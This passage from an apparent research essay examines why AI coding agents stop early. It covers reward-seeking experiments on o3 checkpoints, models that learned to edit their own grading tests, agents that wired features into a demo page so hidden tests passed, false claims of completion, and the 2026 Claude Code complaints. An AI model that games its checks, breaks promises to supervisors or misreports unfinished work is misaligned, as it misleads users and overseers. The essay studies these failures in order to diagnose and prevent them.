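### Reward seeking

Fu traces the behavior to reward seeking, as described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it has some idea of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that has merely learned a high-scoring habit is not reward-seeking. The grader may be a reward model in training, a test's scoring program or a monitor in everyday use.

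A predictable grader could teach a model a habit of coding the main path and stopping, or it could teach the model to seek reward. If the checks changed, the habit would stay the same, but a reward-seeking model would try to work out the new checks and satisfy them.

Ordinary behavior can't reveal reward seeking when the grader rewards what the developer wants, so researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI put the two in conflict. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. The documents never show a model acting on either preference, so the copies can't simply imitate what they read.

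The researchers applied this to checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish a coding task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
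| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. When the documents described coding style instead, the model's average tendency to side with the grader across 14 sets of coding tasks also rose during training. The model's choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

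Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks where the models could edit the tests that graded them, which both learned to do. When the models chose between two ways of building a list in Python, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 points before that training to 86 after it for one model, and from 2 to 15 for the other. Nothing in the invented documents mentioned editing tests, so training on a weak grader seems to have made these models more responsive to graders in general.

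None of these results measure unfinished work. In the promise test, the reward-seeking choice was to complete the task, so reward seeking made the late checkpoint more persistent. Reward seeking should lead to early stopping only when the model believes that little will be checked. The o3 results also come from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the checkpoints had no safety training, so the results may not apply to released models.

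*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint post by Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that reasoning about grading and oversight increased during this kind of training, including on capability tests. Fu cites a rise from 2% to 20.6% in remarks about being evaluated, but he says this was on alignment tests and that the figure for capability tests stayed at zero. A sceptical reply, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, quotes the original post as saying that successful reward hacking remained very low over the same period. A model can think more about its grader without cheating more, and careful programmers also think about likely tests.

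### Three explanations for the same transcript

The request to the agent migrating `/search` also asks for paging and clear error messages. The agent writes one test, which checks that a simple query returns results, then passes it and reports that the endpoint is done. It may have guessed that the grader would check only this, believed that the endpoint was finished, or copied the way people hand over code, with a token test and a confident summary.

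There is strong evidence that honest misjudgement is common. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave ten models sequences of 20 coding requests and ran hidden tests after each request. The agents submitted work once their own tests passed, but passing those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. The paper then showed the models finished code, half of it wrong, and asked whether it was correct. The models were right 53% of the time. An agent that can't recognize incomplete code can stop too soon even if it has learned nothing about its grader.

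This doesn't rule out the other explanations. Training on weak graders could itself be why models write poor tests and accept poor code. Many of the mistakes also weren't omissions. For nearly every model, the most common problem was breaking something the request hadn't asked it to change.

Another experiment found signs of both misjudgement and working to the test. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library for another web framework. In six runs without access to the researchers' 222 tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 of the tests. One agent considered testing in a browser and decided that its unit tests "cover the logic", which looks like an honest mistake.

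In the other 12 runs, the agents could run the tests and see which ones failed, but couldn't see the test code. Eleven runs scored 221 or 222. However, the tests ran on a demo page, and in seven of the runs the agent had built at least one of the table's four main functions into that page, leaving the library's version unused or missing. When the researchers disabled the resizing code in one such library, all 29 resizing tests still passed. One agent had planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". Because the agents knew how they were being checked, the result shows how they respond to a visible target, but doesn't show that training taught them to imagine one.

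There is less direct evidence for imitation as a cause. Programmers do hand over code with thin tests, and models learn from a great deal of their work, but none of these experiments isolates that influence.

### Changing the grader while the task stays the same

Højmark and colleagues' method could distinguish working to a guessed grader from misjudgement and imitation. One copy of a model would learn from invented documents that graders check error messages and ignore paging, and the other would learn the reverse. Both copies would then get the same `/search` task, which asks for error messages and paging. If the model works to a guessed grader, each copy should tend to skip the part it believes graders ignore. If the cause is misjudgement or imitation, both copies should skip the same things.

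The documents would also have to state that users want whatever the grader ignores. Otherwise the model might infer that users don't care about it and leave it out in good faith. Stating in the prompt what the grader rewards would be simpler, but a capable model might recognize the statement as a test and change its behavior.

To measure misjudgement, researchers could take solutions that an agent had declared finished and show each one to the same model beside a complete solution. If the model reliably picks the complete one, it was able to recognise that work was missing. To test for imitation, they could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same solutions, one with thorough hand-offs and the other with cursory ones, then train both with reinforcement learning under the same grader and check whether the difference persists.

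None of these studies ran the most direct test of whether weak graders cause early stopping, which would be to vary the grader during training. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks with the same number of checks, keeping the checks fixed for one copy and choosing them at random for the other, and then count how many requirements each copy met on new tasks.

### Building a better grader

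Tests work better when they are both hidden and varied. A model that can't see the test code can still learn from its scores that certain parts of the task never matter. Drawing different checks each time prevents this but makes the scores noisier. If three of ten requirements are checked at random, an attempt that meets nine of them fails 30% of the time, depending on which three are drawn. Averaging over many attempts or checking more requirements reduces the noise.

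Random pass-or-fail checks also give little guidance to an agent that is far from finishing. Going from three requirements to four raises its pass rate by only 2.5 percentage points. A rubric that scores each requirement separately fixes that, since each one adds 0.1 points to the reward no matter how many the agent has already met. But the agent can then score higher by skipping a hard requirement. At the earlier penalty of 0.005 points per step, a requirement that takes 30 steps loses the agent 0.15 points and earns it only 0.1. A bonus for meeting all ten requirements would help.

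A grader can also penalize false claims of completion. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and the grader gives 0.1 for each one met and subtracts 0.1 for each one the agent falsely claims to have met. An agent that meets three and claims all ten scores −0.4. It would score 0.3 if it admitted to meeting only three, and 1 if it met all ten. Without the partial credit, an honest "not finished" would earn nothing, and the penalty could make quitting early the better choice, as Gate-Neg's did.

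This penalty works only if the grader checks the claims. If it always checks the same three requirements, false claims about the other seven go unpenalized. The penalty also applies to honest mistakes, and an agent could avoid it by describing everything as unverified, so correct claims should receive a small extra reward.

Fu reports that better examples for supervised fine-tuning can also help a lot, but again gives no figures. No grader captures everything the user wants, and *The Verification Horizon* warns that training widens the gap between what a grader measures and what people intended. Even a very good grader may not remove reward seeking. A model that finishes a task because it expects a thorough check gets the same score as one that finishes because the user asked, so training rewards both equally. The first may still stop early in everyday use if it believes nobody will check.

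## Do context limits, effort settings and product changes cut work short?

How often a trained model stops early can depend on how a developer runs it. The developer can change the size of the context window, the effort setting and the product's hidden instructions without retraining the model. These possible causes are easier to test than a length penalty or a weak grader, because anyone who controls the setting can change it and repeat the task.

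### "Context anxiety"

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, even if plenty of room remained. Cognition, which was adapting its coding agent Devin to the model, called this behaviour "context anxiety". Sonnet 4.5 was the first model the company had seen track its own context window, but it consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, giving very precise but wrong estimates.

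An instruction at the start of the conversation didn't fix the problem, so Cognition put reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. It also switched on a version with a million-token window but capped the agent's use at 200,000 tokens, and the model then behaved normally. After 150,000 tokens, an agent has used 15% of the larger window, compared with 75% of a 200,000-token window.

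This suggests that the model stopped because of its estimate of how much context it had left. If long conversations alone made it stop, the larger window wouldn't have helped. But Cognition gives no counts, and the million-token version may have differed in other ways.

Anthropic, by contrast, said that training Claude Haiku 4.5 to track how much context it had used helped limit laziness. Both accounts may be right, since a model that underestimates its remaining context may rush unnecessarily, and an accurate estimate would prevent that.

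Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5 describes a milder version of the problem. In very long sessions, the model occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to summarise and hand over, or trims its own work. This happens most often when the harness shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to hide the countdown if they can, or else to tell the model that it has ample context left. That reassurance should be true, or the agent may run out of context in the middle of a step.

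Training under budgets could explain why a countdown has this effect. The agents that Lamb and colleagues trained saw their remaining budget throughout and got more reward for finishing within it. Such an agent could learn to wrap up as the number falls, even when there is no need. Anthropic hasn't said whether it trained Fable 5 with a countdown. Cognition noticed that Sonnet 4.5 ran many tool calls at once early in its window and became more cautious near the end. It took this as a sign that the model had been trained to anticipate how many tokens its calls would use.

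### When hidden thinking uses up the limit

Hidden thinking counts towards `max_tokens`, so it can leave too little room for the reply. Anthropic warns in its guide to Fable 5.1 that at the two highest effort levels the model may draft much of a long document in its thinking and then write it out again as the reply.

Suppose the limit is 16,000 tokens and the user wants a 9,000-token report. If the model writes the report directly, it fits. If the model first drafts the whole report in its thinking, only 7,000 tokens remain, and the user gets about three-quarters of the report. To someone who can't see the thinking, the reply seems to stop at less than half the limit. If the thinking uses all 16,000 tokens, there is no reply, and the sample agent in Anthropic's guide would exit its loop and print an empty line.

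Raising the effort level can therefore leave a long document less complete. Anthropic recommends the "high" level, below the top two, for such requests. Developers who need a higher level should leave room in the token limit for the thinking as well as the reply, and tell the model what the limit is. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic suggests a limit of 128,000 tokens for long coding turns.

### Summaries that drop open items

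Compaction, which replaces older conversation with a summary, can make an agent stop too early if the summary leaves out part of the task. Suppose the developer who asked for five endpoints also said at the start that `/reports` must keep accepting the old date format. If the summary records only "migrate five endpoints, three done", the agent can migrate the other two and report that everything is finished, with no record of the date format requirement.

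When Cognition let Sonnet 4.5 rely on its own notes in place of Devin's memory system, the model sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and its performance got worse. In some cases it used more tokens writing summaries than solving the problem.

The losses also build up over a long run. Suppose, for illustration, that each new summary has a 95% chance of keeping a particular requirement. The requirement then has about a 60% chance of surviving ten summaries (0.95¹⁰), so a small flaw in summarising could matter on jobs that last for days. A harness can protect the original request by copying it unchanged into every new context window, but that doesn't protect instructions the user gave later.

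Anthropic gives developers a summarising instruction for Fable 5.1 that tells the model to record exactly what the user asked for or ruled out, what is complete, and anything still open or promised. The model should keep the user's side of the conversation close to the original wording but can condense its own explanations much further. Anthropic also suggests trying later compaction on this model, which would mean fewer summaries and fewer chances to lose information.

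### What an effort setting changes

The effort setting controls how much a model thinks and acts before it answers. In Claude Code, the user picks a level or keeps the default, and the program sends it to the model with each request. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, higher levels generally produce better answers but take longer and use more of the customer's allowance.

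An effort level doesn't set a fixed number of tokens. Older Claude models worked with a thinking budget, but Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think on each turn. Two requests at the same effort level can therefore get very different amounts of thinking.

Effort levels with the same name aren't equivalent across models. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 at medium effort did at least as well as Opus 5 at high effort on coding tasks. At the same level, Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5. Opus 5.5 defaults to medium and Opus 5 to high, so a user who switches models and sees the lower label isn't necessarily getting less work. Changing from high to medium on the same model does lower the requested effort.

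Less thinking could plausibly lead to early stopping, because a model has to compare its work with the request to tell whether it has finished, and it can do that in its thinking. The published evidence for this is thin. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 searches less often and answers from memory more often at low effort, which is less thorough but isn't the same as stopping early. In NL2Repo-Bench, Qwen's thinking model stopped far sooner than the version without extended thinking. A direct test would run one model on the same long tasks at every effort level and count the unmet requirements.

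### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

The best-documented complaint about these settings came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that on 2 April 2026 she filed a report on Claude Code's GitHub page saying the tool had become unusable for complex engineering after its February updates. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* quotes her as saying that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences.

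The figures came from the logs of one developer, Ben Vanik, who posted the full analysis online as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the text, which ends with a plea to Anthropic to restore the model's "ability to think". The analysis covers 6,852 sessions, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of thinking between 30 January and 1 April.

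| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the agent hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Hits by the stop hook | 0 | 0 | 173 (to 25 March) |

The stop hook is a script that runs when the agent tries to end its turn. It searches the agent's last message for about 50 phrases, such as "good stopping point" and "should I continue". If it finds one, it blocks the stop and tells the agent to continue. The 173 hits average about ten a day, although a quarter of them came on 18 March.

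### What the hook counted

By Vanik's categories, 73 of the hits were for disowning a problem ("not caused by my changes"), 40 for asking permission to continue, 18 for premature stopping, 14 for calling something a known limitation, and 4 for blaming the length of the session. Most therefore weren't for stopping early in the usual sense. The category counts add up to only 149 and the daily counts to 176, so the total of 173 is approximate.

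Permission requests, premature stops and remarks about session length make up 62 of the 149 phrase matches, or about 42%. Denying responsibility for a problem can also leave requested work undone, because the project's rules told Claude to investigate every failing test. But a phrase match can't show whether Claude caused the failure or could have fixed it.

The script also ignores context. It flags an agent that writes "I fixed an existing bug" or says a function was "getting long", but not one that announces "Next, I'll migrate `/search`" and ends its turn. The count therefore includes some false alarms and misses some real stops.

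The zero before 8 March is harder to interpret. Vanik built the hook in response to the behaviour and added each phrase after a particular incident, but he doesn't say when he installed it. If he installed it on 8 March, the earlier zero is not evidence that the behaviour was absent before then.

He also went from running one to three sessions at once in February to five or ten in early March, which could have produced more hits without any change in Claude. But the logs contain 7,348 user prompts from 1 February to 7 March and only 3,975 from then until 1 April, which makes that explanation less likely. At the later rate of hits per prompt, the earlier period would have produced about 320 hits. So if the hook was already running in February, the change was real. Searching the saved February transcripts for the same phrases would show whether the change was real.

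The other measures don't depend on the hook. The agent read fewer files before editing, and Vanik interrupted it more often. These changes suggest that the work got worse, but different projects or less patience on Vanik's part could partly explain them. They also don't measure how much the agent left unfinished.

### Was Claude thinking less?

Laurenzo's report blamed a reduction in Claude's thinking. The text of that thinking disappeared from the logs between 5 and 12 March, so the analysis estimated its length from the signature, a coded string attached to each thinking block. In the 7,146 blocks where the text was still visible, signature length and text length had a correlation of 0.971.

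| Period | Estimated median thinking (characters) |
|---|---|
| 30 January to 8 February | 2,200 |
| Late February | 720 |
| 1 to 5 March | 560 |
| From 12 March | 600 |

If the estimates are right, thinking fell sharply in February and hardly changed when the text disappeared, so hiding the text can't have caused the drop. The drop also doesn't explain why the hits began on 8 March, since estimated thinking had already been low for more than a week.

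Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on GitHub and copied his answer to Hacker News as bcherny. He said the March change hid the model's thinking from users but did not affect how much it thought. He pointed to two other changes: adaptive thinking had become the default with Opus 4.6 on 9 February, and the default effort level had dropped to medium in early March. Users who wanted more thinking could raise the effort level.

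Adaptive thinking fits the timing of the February drop. But Cherny's reply also implies that the visible text was a summary of the thinking. If so, the analysis calibrated its estimates against summaries. The number of files read per edit also fell most steeply before 9 February, from 21.8 in the last week of January to 6.3 a week later. The January figure is weak evidence, though, because the logs cover only the last three days of that week.

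In the Hacker News thread, Vanik replied that he had been running at maximum effort with adaptive thinking turned off. If he had used those settings throughout, neither of Cherny's changes explains his results. He believed that Anthropic was varying the amount of thinking with the load on its servers. His analysis offers some support for this. The typical signature length varied across hours of the day by a factor of 8.8 after 8 March, compared with 2.6 before. But the later factor is also 2.6 if the two highest hours are excluded, and those hours contain only 63 of nearly 12,000 blocks.

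Cherny later read five transcripts from another user, whose sessions had all run at high effort. Claude had done no thinking on the turns where it made up facts such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He concluded that adaptive thinking was probably allocating too little reasoning to some turns and suggested turning it off. The user tried this and reported similarly poor results.

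### Anthropic's explanation

On 23 April 2026, Anthropic published three causes of the complaints about Claude Code, with dates. It said that the API was unaffected and that it never intentionally degrades its models. OpenAI never published a similar account for GPT-4.

Anthropic lowered the default effort level because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's internal tests, medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence" and much faster answers on most tasks. Users disliked the change, and the company reversed it.

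The second cause was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier thinking in the conversation so that the model can later see why it acted as it did. Anthropic wanted to clear old thinking once, when a user resumed a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The bug cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. An agent could still see its edits, but it progressively lost the reasons for them. A plan that existed only in its thinking would have been lost too. Anthropic mentions forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices, but not early stopping.

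The third was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 unless the task needed more. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The 100-word limit might also discourage an agent from listing unfinished work, but Anthropic does not report measuring this.

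The dates show which of these changes could have affected the hook's count:

| Change | Dates | In Anthropic's post? | In force during the hits of 8 to 25 March? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive thinking by default | From 9 February | No | Yes |
| Default effort lowered to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Yes | Yes |
| Thinking hidden from users | Phased in from 5 March | No | Yes |
| Bug that cleared earlier thinking | 26 March to 10 April | Yes | No |
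| Limits on message length | 16 to 20 April | Yes | No |

Of the three published causes, only the lower default effort was in effect when the hook was firing, and it wouldn't have applied if Vanik had already set his own level. The causes in Anthropic's post may well explain many of the complaints from late March and April, but they probably don't fully explain the report that made the case famous. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the models themselves were not the cause, which is a fair reading of Anthropic's account. That account leaves out adaptive thinking, which is harder to classify because the product switches it on but the model determines how much thinking to do.

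Other users' reports suggest that the decline affected more than one team. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, complained of two weeks of sloppy work at the maximum effort setting. The bug was active for much of that time and could have affected him at any effort level. The head of the security company TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, according to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026). The team tracked defects, security problems and task completion, but without separate numbers for each, we can't tell how much of the drop was unfinished work.

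Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that the company denied the effort change was related to a shortage. Anthropic later acknowledged, however, that demand had stretched its infrastructure. Both statements could be true, and we can't determine the motive from Vanik's logs or the published dates.

There is good evidence that Claude Code got worse for many users in the spring of 2026, but much weaker evidence that it stopped early more often. The evidence for early stopping comes mainly from one developer's logs and a phrase detector with no stated installation date, and several settings changed at once during that period. Anthropic could separate the causes by replaying the same long tasks with one change reversed at a time, as it did for the lines of its system prompt. It has promised to test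 every future change to that prompt more broadly and to gradually roll out changes that might reduce quality. Those tests will catch early stopping only if they include long tasks and count what the agent leaves undone.

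## Does telling or forcing an agent to continue get the work done?

The simplest response to an agent that has stopped early is to type "continue". If the agent then does the missing work, it was capable of it, so the reply is also a rough test of ability. Developers can also have the harness send this reply automatically, remove the agent's means of ending the run, or tell it in the prompt to keep going.

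### The "continue" test

Suppose an agent migrating five endpoints finishes three, says that `/search` is next and ends its turn. The developer replies "continue", and the agent migrates the other two and updates their tests. It could almost certainly have finished the job without the reply. The reply tests the agent from the point where it stopped, which a fresh attempt at `/search` would not do.

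But replying "continue" does more than restart the agent. A user who writes it evidently thinks something is missing, and an agent that sincerely reported all five endpoints as done may look again for that reason alone. The reply can also grant permission. An agent that paused before deleting customer records was right to stop, even though it does the work once the user agrees. A new turn also brings a new allowance of tokens, so an agent whose output was cut off at `max_tokens` will usually resume.

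Repeating the message gives the agent more chances to succeed by luck. An agent with a 20% chance of getting `/search` right on each try has a 67% chance of getting it right at least once in five tries (1 − 0.8⁵). Anyone using the test should therefore set the number of replies in advance.

An agent that produces nothing new when told to continue may still be able to do the work. Its earlier claim that everything is finished is now part of its context, and it may repeat that claim. A more specific message, such as "`/search` still contains a stub", can show whether the agent was unable to do the work or didn't know that any remained.

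Telling an agent to continue works best when the agent has stopped mid-task. In the earlier illustration, a model with a 1% chance of wrongly stopping at each of 200 points finishes about 13% of its runs. If the harness replies "continue" after each stop and the reply always works, allowing one reply per run raises that share to 40%, allowing three raises it to 86%, and allowing five raises it to 98%.

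The harness still needs some check of the work to determine when to stop replying. More steps also don't guarantee more finished work. On *Argo-Bench* (2026), a set of business data tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 197 and 250 model calls per task, but neither scored higher than Claude Opus 5.5, which averaged 82.

### PaperBench's two harnesses

The clearest experiment on forced continuation is in *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which used models that are now old. The researchers asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each agent had a computer with a graphics processor and up to 12 hours to write the code and a script that reruns the experiments. The researchers worked with the papers' authors to list 8,316 requirements, and an AI judge decided which ones each agent had met. The score is the share met, weighted by importance.

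In the main harness, BasicAgent, the model could end the run by calling an "end task" tool. The prompt told it to keep working until time ran out and not to stop before it had replicated every result. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often ended early anyway, claiming they had finished or had run into a problem they couldn't solve.

Most of the time, the models justified stopping by claiming that the task was only a partial replication. The task instructions partly supported this, since they warned that the agent might not finish everything and told it not to worry if it failed to reproduce some parts. But they also told it to use all the available time unless it had reproduced all the core contributions.

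The researchers then built IterativeAgent, which has no tool for ending the run. They also changed the prompts, telling the model at every step to take only the next one. If the model replied without a tool call, the harness added a message that there was plenty of time and that the most important parts should come first.

| Model | BasicAgent (can end the run) | IterativeAgent (can't end the run) | Papers on which the average score rose |
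|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% | 18 of 20 |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% | 20 of 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% | 6 of 20 |

The improvement for o1 is unlikely to be noise, since its average rose on every paper. The gain for o3-mini is less even, with more than a third of it coming from a single paper, on which its average rose from 2% to 45.5%.

### Why one model did worse

Both harnesses gave o1 the same papers and 12 hours, and IterativeAgent added no information about the research. So o1 could have done at least some of the extra work it did with IterativeAgent when it ran in BasicAgent, which means many of the BasicAgent runs it ended early were cases of premature completion.

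Forcing o1 to continue produced much more code but no more working experiments. The share of coding requirements it met rose from 19.5% to 43.3%, but its score on requirements that the code actually run was 5.7% before and 4.5% after. It matched none of the papers' results in either harness.

Even more time helped o1 little. With 36 hours, it scored 26.0%, and hourly snapshots on a few of the papers showed its score mostly levelling off after the first hour. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) cites this plateau as a reason to cap its own runs at one hour. On three of the papers, the best attempts by people who had or were studying for PhDs in machine learning reached 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. By then o1 was no longer stopping early, but Starace and colleagues conclude that it failed to work out how to improve what it had.

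Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the one model that didn't often end early, so removing the tool could do little to improve its score. The new prompts are therefore the most likely reason for its lower score. The researchers suspect that these prompts suited OpenAI's models better, and that Claude might have beaten o1 in a version of BasicAgent that only blocked early endings, but they don't report testing one. An agent that has no way to stop may also damage work it has already done. *Termination Lag* (2026) cites research on coding agents in which later edits undid a correct fix.

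IterativeAgent changed the prompts and removed the tool at the same time, so we can't tell from the scores how much each change contributed. The prompts probably had some effect on their own, since Starace and colleagues found that asking for only the next step made models much less likely to finish early.

### Evidence from 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison with 2026 models, and cost may be one reason. A 12-hour o1 run on one paper cost about $400, plus $66 for grading. At those prices, three runs on each of 20 papers would cost about $28,000 for one model in one harness.

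The closest recent evidence is *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), which compares two ways of deciding when a session is over. In one, the agent had to report its status with a marker, and the session ended if it left the marker out. In the other, the harness checked whether the reply contained a tool call. Agents completed 40.8% of tasks under the marker rule and 53.8% under the tool-call rule.

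The marker rule left 22.7% of sessions at a dead end, and the tool-call rule left none. But the reporting instructions also differed, so the rule for ending the session may not explain all of the 13-point difference. The tool-call rule did better on seven deployments, by 4 to 68 points, and worse on one, by 25 points. As in PaperBench, a change that helped most models hurt another, so a developer can't assume that a harness tuned for one model will suit the next.

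### The 20% claim for GPT-4.1

A persistence instruction, meaning prompt text that tells an agent to continue until the task is complete, is much cheaper than a new harness. The best-known figure for its effect comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, published in 2025. The company recommended three reminders for every agent prompt:

- Keep going until the user's request is completely resolved, and end the turn only when sure of that.
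- Use tools to read files instead of guessing what they contain.
- Plan before each tool call and reflect on the result (optional).

OpenAI reported that the three reminders together raised GPT-4.1's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source projects, by "close to 20%". It gave a separate figure only for planning, which raised the pass rate by 4%, so its results don't show how much of the gain came from persistence, though people sometimes credit persistence with all of it.

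The size of the gain is also unclear, because the 20% could be relative or in percentage points. GPT-4.1 solved about 55% of the problems. If it reached that score with the reminders, it started near 46% with a relative gain, or near 35% with a gain of 20 percentage points. OpenAI labeled the percentage-point gains in its launch announcement as absolute, but did not label the gain in the guide.

The prompt behind the best score was also much longer than three reminders. It included instructions to make a tool call whenever the model said it would, to test the code many times, and to remember that hidden tests "must also pass". The last instruction targets agents that do only what they expect a grader to check. The benchmark records only whether the bug was fixed, so the score doesn't show how many of the extra successes came from runs that would otherwise have stopped early.

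There is evidence that instructions to continue can fail. BasicAgent's prompt contained many of them, and most models still quit. A Cursor user running GPT-5.5 reported that telling the agent to finish the edits in the same turn made no difference. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) says that GPT-5.1 may end long tasks prematurely and calls this behaviour "promptable", without giving figures. These accounts could all be correct if models respond differently to such instructions.

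OpenAI's advice has also changed from model to model. The GPT-4.1 prompt told the agent never to end its turn without solving the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns against absolute words such as "never" for matters of judgement, and suggests resolving a request "in the fewest useful tool loops". OpenAI's text for GPT-6.2 again tells the agent to persist. A developer who reuses an old prompt with a new model may therefore be correcting a fault that the new model doesn't have.

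### What the current wording is meant to prevent

Anthropic recommends two additions to the system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, one about working unattended and one about the scope of the request. Most of their lines correspond to a particular way of stopping:

| Instruction | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| The user isn't watching and can't answer questions during the task. | The agent asks "Shall I start on `/search`?" while the developer is asleep. |
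| Check the last paragraph. If it is a plan, a question or a promise, do that work now. | The agent writes "Next, I'll migrate `/search`" and makes no tool call. |
| Don't stop because the session is long. | The agent hands over after the third endpoint. |
| The request sets the scope of the work. | The agent treats three "core" endpoints as the whole job. |
| If one part is blocked, complete the others and say what is missing. | The agent abandons `/reports` because `/search` has the wrong address. |

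Checking the last paragraph is clever because the agent only has to recognise a promise in text it has just written, not judge whether the whole project is complete. But the check can't catch an agent that ends with a confident but false "All five endpoints are done". The lines about scope are meant for that case, and they require more of the agent, which has to compare its work with the original request.

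According to Anthropic, the sentence saying that the user is not watching produces much of the effect, and developers should keep it as written. It removes the agent's reason to ask questions, since no answer will come. I can imagine it backfiring in a model that works harder when it expects its work to be checked, because the model might take "not watching" to mean that nobody will look at the result. Adding that someone will review the work in the morning would avoid this, but there is no published test of either version.

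OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* contains very similar text. If the final message is a suggested next step, a plan or a request for a routine decision, the agent should take the step itself if it is authorized to. It should address every part of the request and verify the result before finishing. OpenAI adds that a higher effort setting can help the model persist through these final checks. Two competing companies recommend nearly the same remedy, which suggests that both model families have the problem, but not that the remedy works equally well on both.

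### Fewer questions, including useful ones

Anthropic warns that its text can make Fable 5.1 less likely to ask about ambiguous requests, and advises developers to test this on their own tasks. An instruction that discourages an agent from asking "Shall I start on `/search`?" can also discourage it from asking "Did you mean the old index or the new one?" A wrong guess about the index could waste a night's work.

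OpenAI suggested telling GPT-5 to proceed on the most reasonable assumption and document it afterwards, rather than ask people to confirm it. Its suggested instructions for GPT-5.1 go further. If the user asks "should we do x?" and the agent's answer is yes, it should go ahead and do x.

Suppose the developer asks, "Should we drop the old date format from `/reports`?" An agent following the GPT-5.1 text might agree and remove the format. Anthropic's text for Fable 5.1 makes an exception for this. When the user is asking a question or thinking out loud, the agent should give its assessment and stop. I think that's the better default, because a developer who wants the change can easily ask for it, while undoing an unwanted change takes work.

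Both companies keep exceptions for destructive actions and real changes of scope. They also try to reduce how much work a question holds up. Under Fable 5.1's instructions, the agent should do everything that doesn't depend on the answer before asking. With GPT-6.2, developers can add a tool that sends the user a question while the agent carries on with other work. The agent could ask which index to use, migrate `/reports` in the meantime, and return to `/search` when the answer arrives. This addresses the trade-off more directly than rewording the prompt, but it helps only when some of the work doesn't depend on the answer.

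### The comparison nobody has published

Apart from the figures for GPT-4.1, these guides contain no measurements of how well persistence instructions work. A useful experiment would run one model on the same long tasks under four conditions, covering each combination of having or lacking the instruction and having or lacking the option to end the run. This would separate the effects of the two changes that IterativeAgent combined. In the conditions without the instruction, neutral text of the same length should replace it.

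The researchers would then count the requirements left undone, using tests the agent can't see, and record the tokens used. Some tasks should contain a decision that only the user can make, to show how many useful questions the instruction suppresses. Others should start with the work already complete, to show whether the agent invents more work. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) similarly compares stopping rules by starting each task from both a complete and an incomplete state. It reports that its lower rate of premature stopping came with a tradeoff.

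If 16% of runs stop early, as in Fei and colleagues' research tasks, and the instruction halves that rate, the experiment would need about 255 runs with the instruction and 255 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 5% stop early, it would need about 900 of each. A developer who adds the instruction and watches 20 overnight jobs will therefore learn very little about whether it worked.

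A vendor has the resources to do this. Removing one line of the prompt at a time, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's system prompt, would also show whether the sentence about the user not watching matters as much as the company says.

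## Can an outside check decide when the work is done?

A persistence instruction still leaves the agent to judge whether it has finished. The harness can instead have a script or a second model check the work whenever the agent tries to stop, and end the run only if the work passes.

### The check-and-continue loop

Most of these designs follow the same steps:

1. The agent's turn ends, and the harness runs a completion check.
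2. If the work passes, the run ends.
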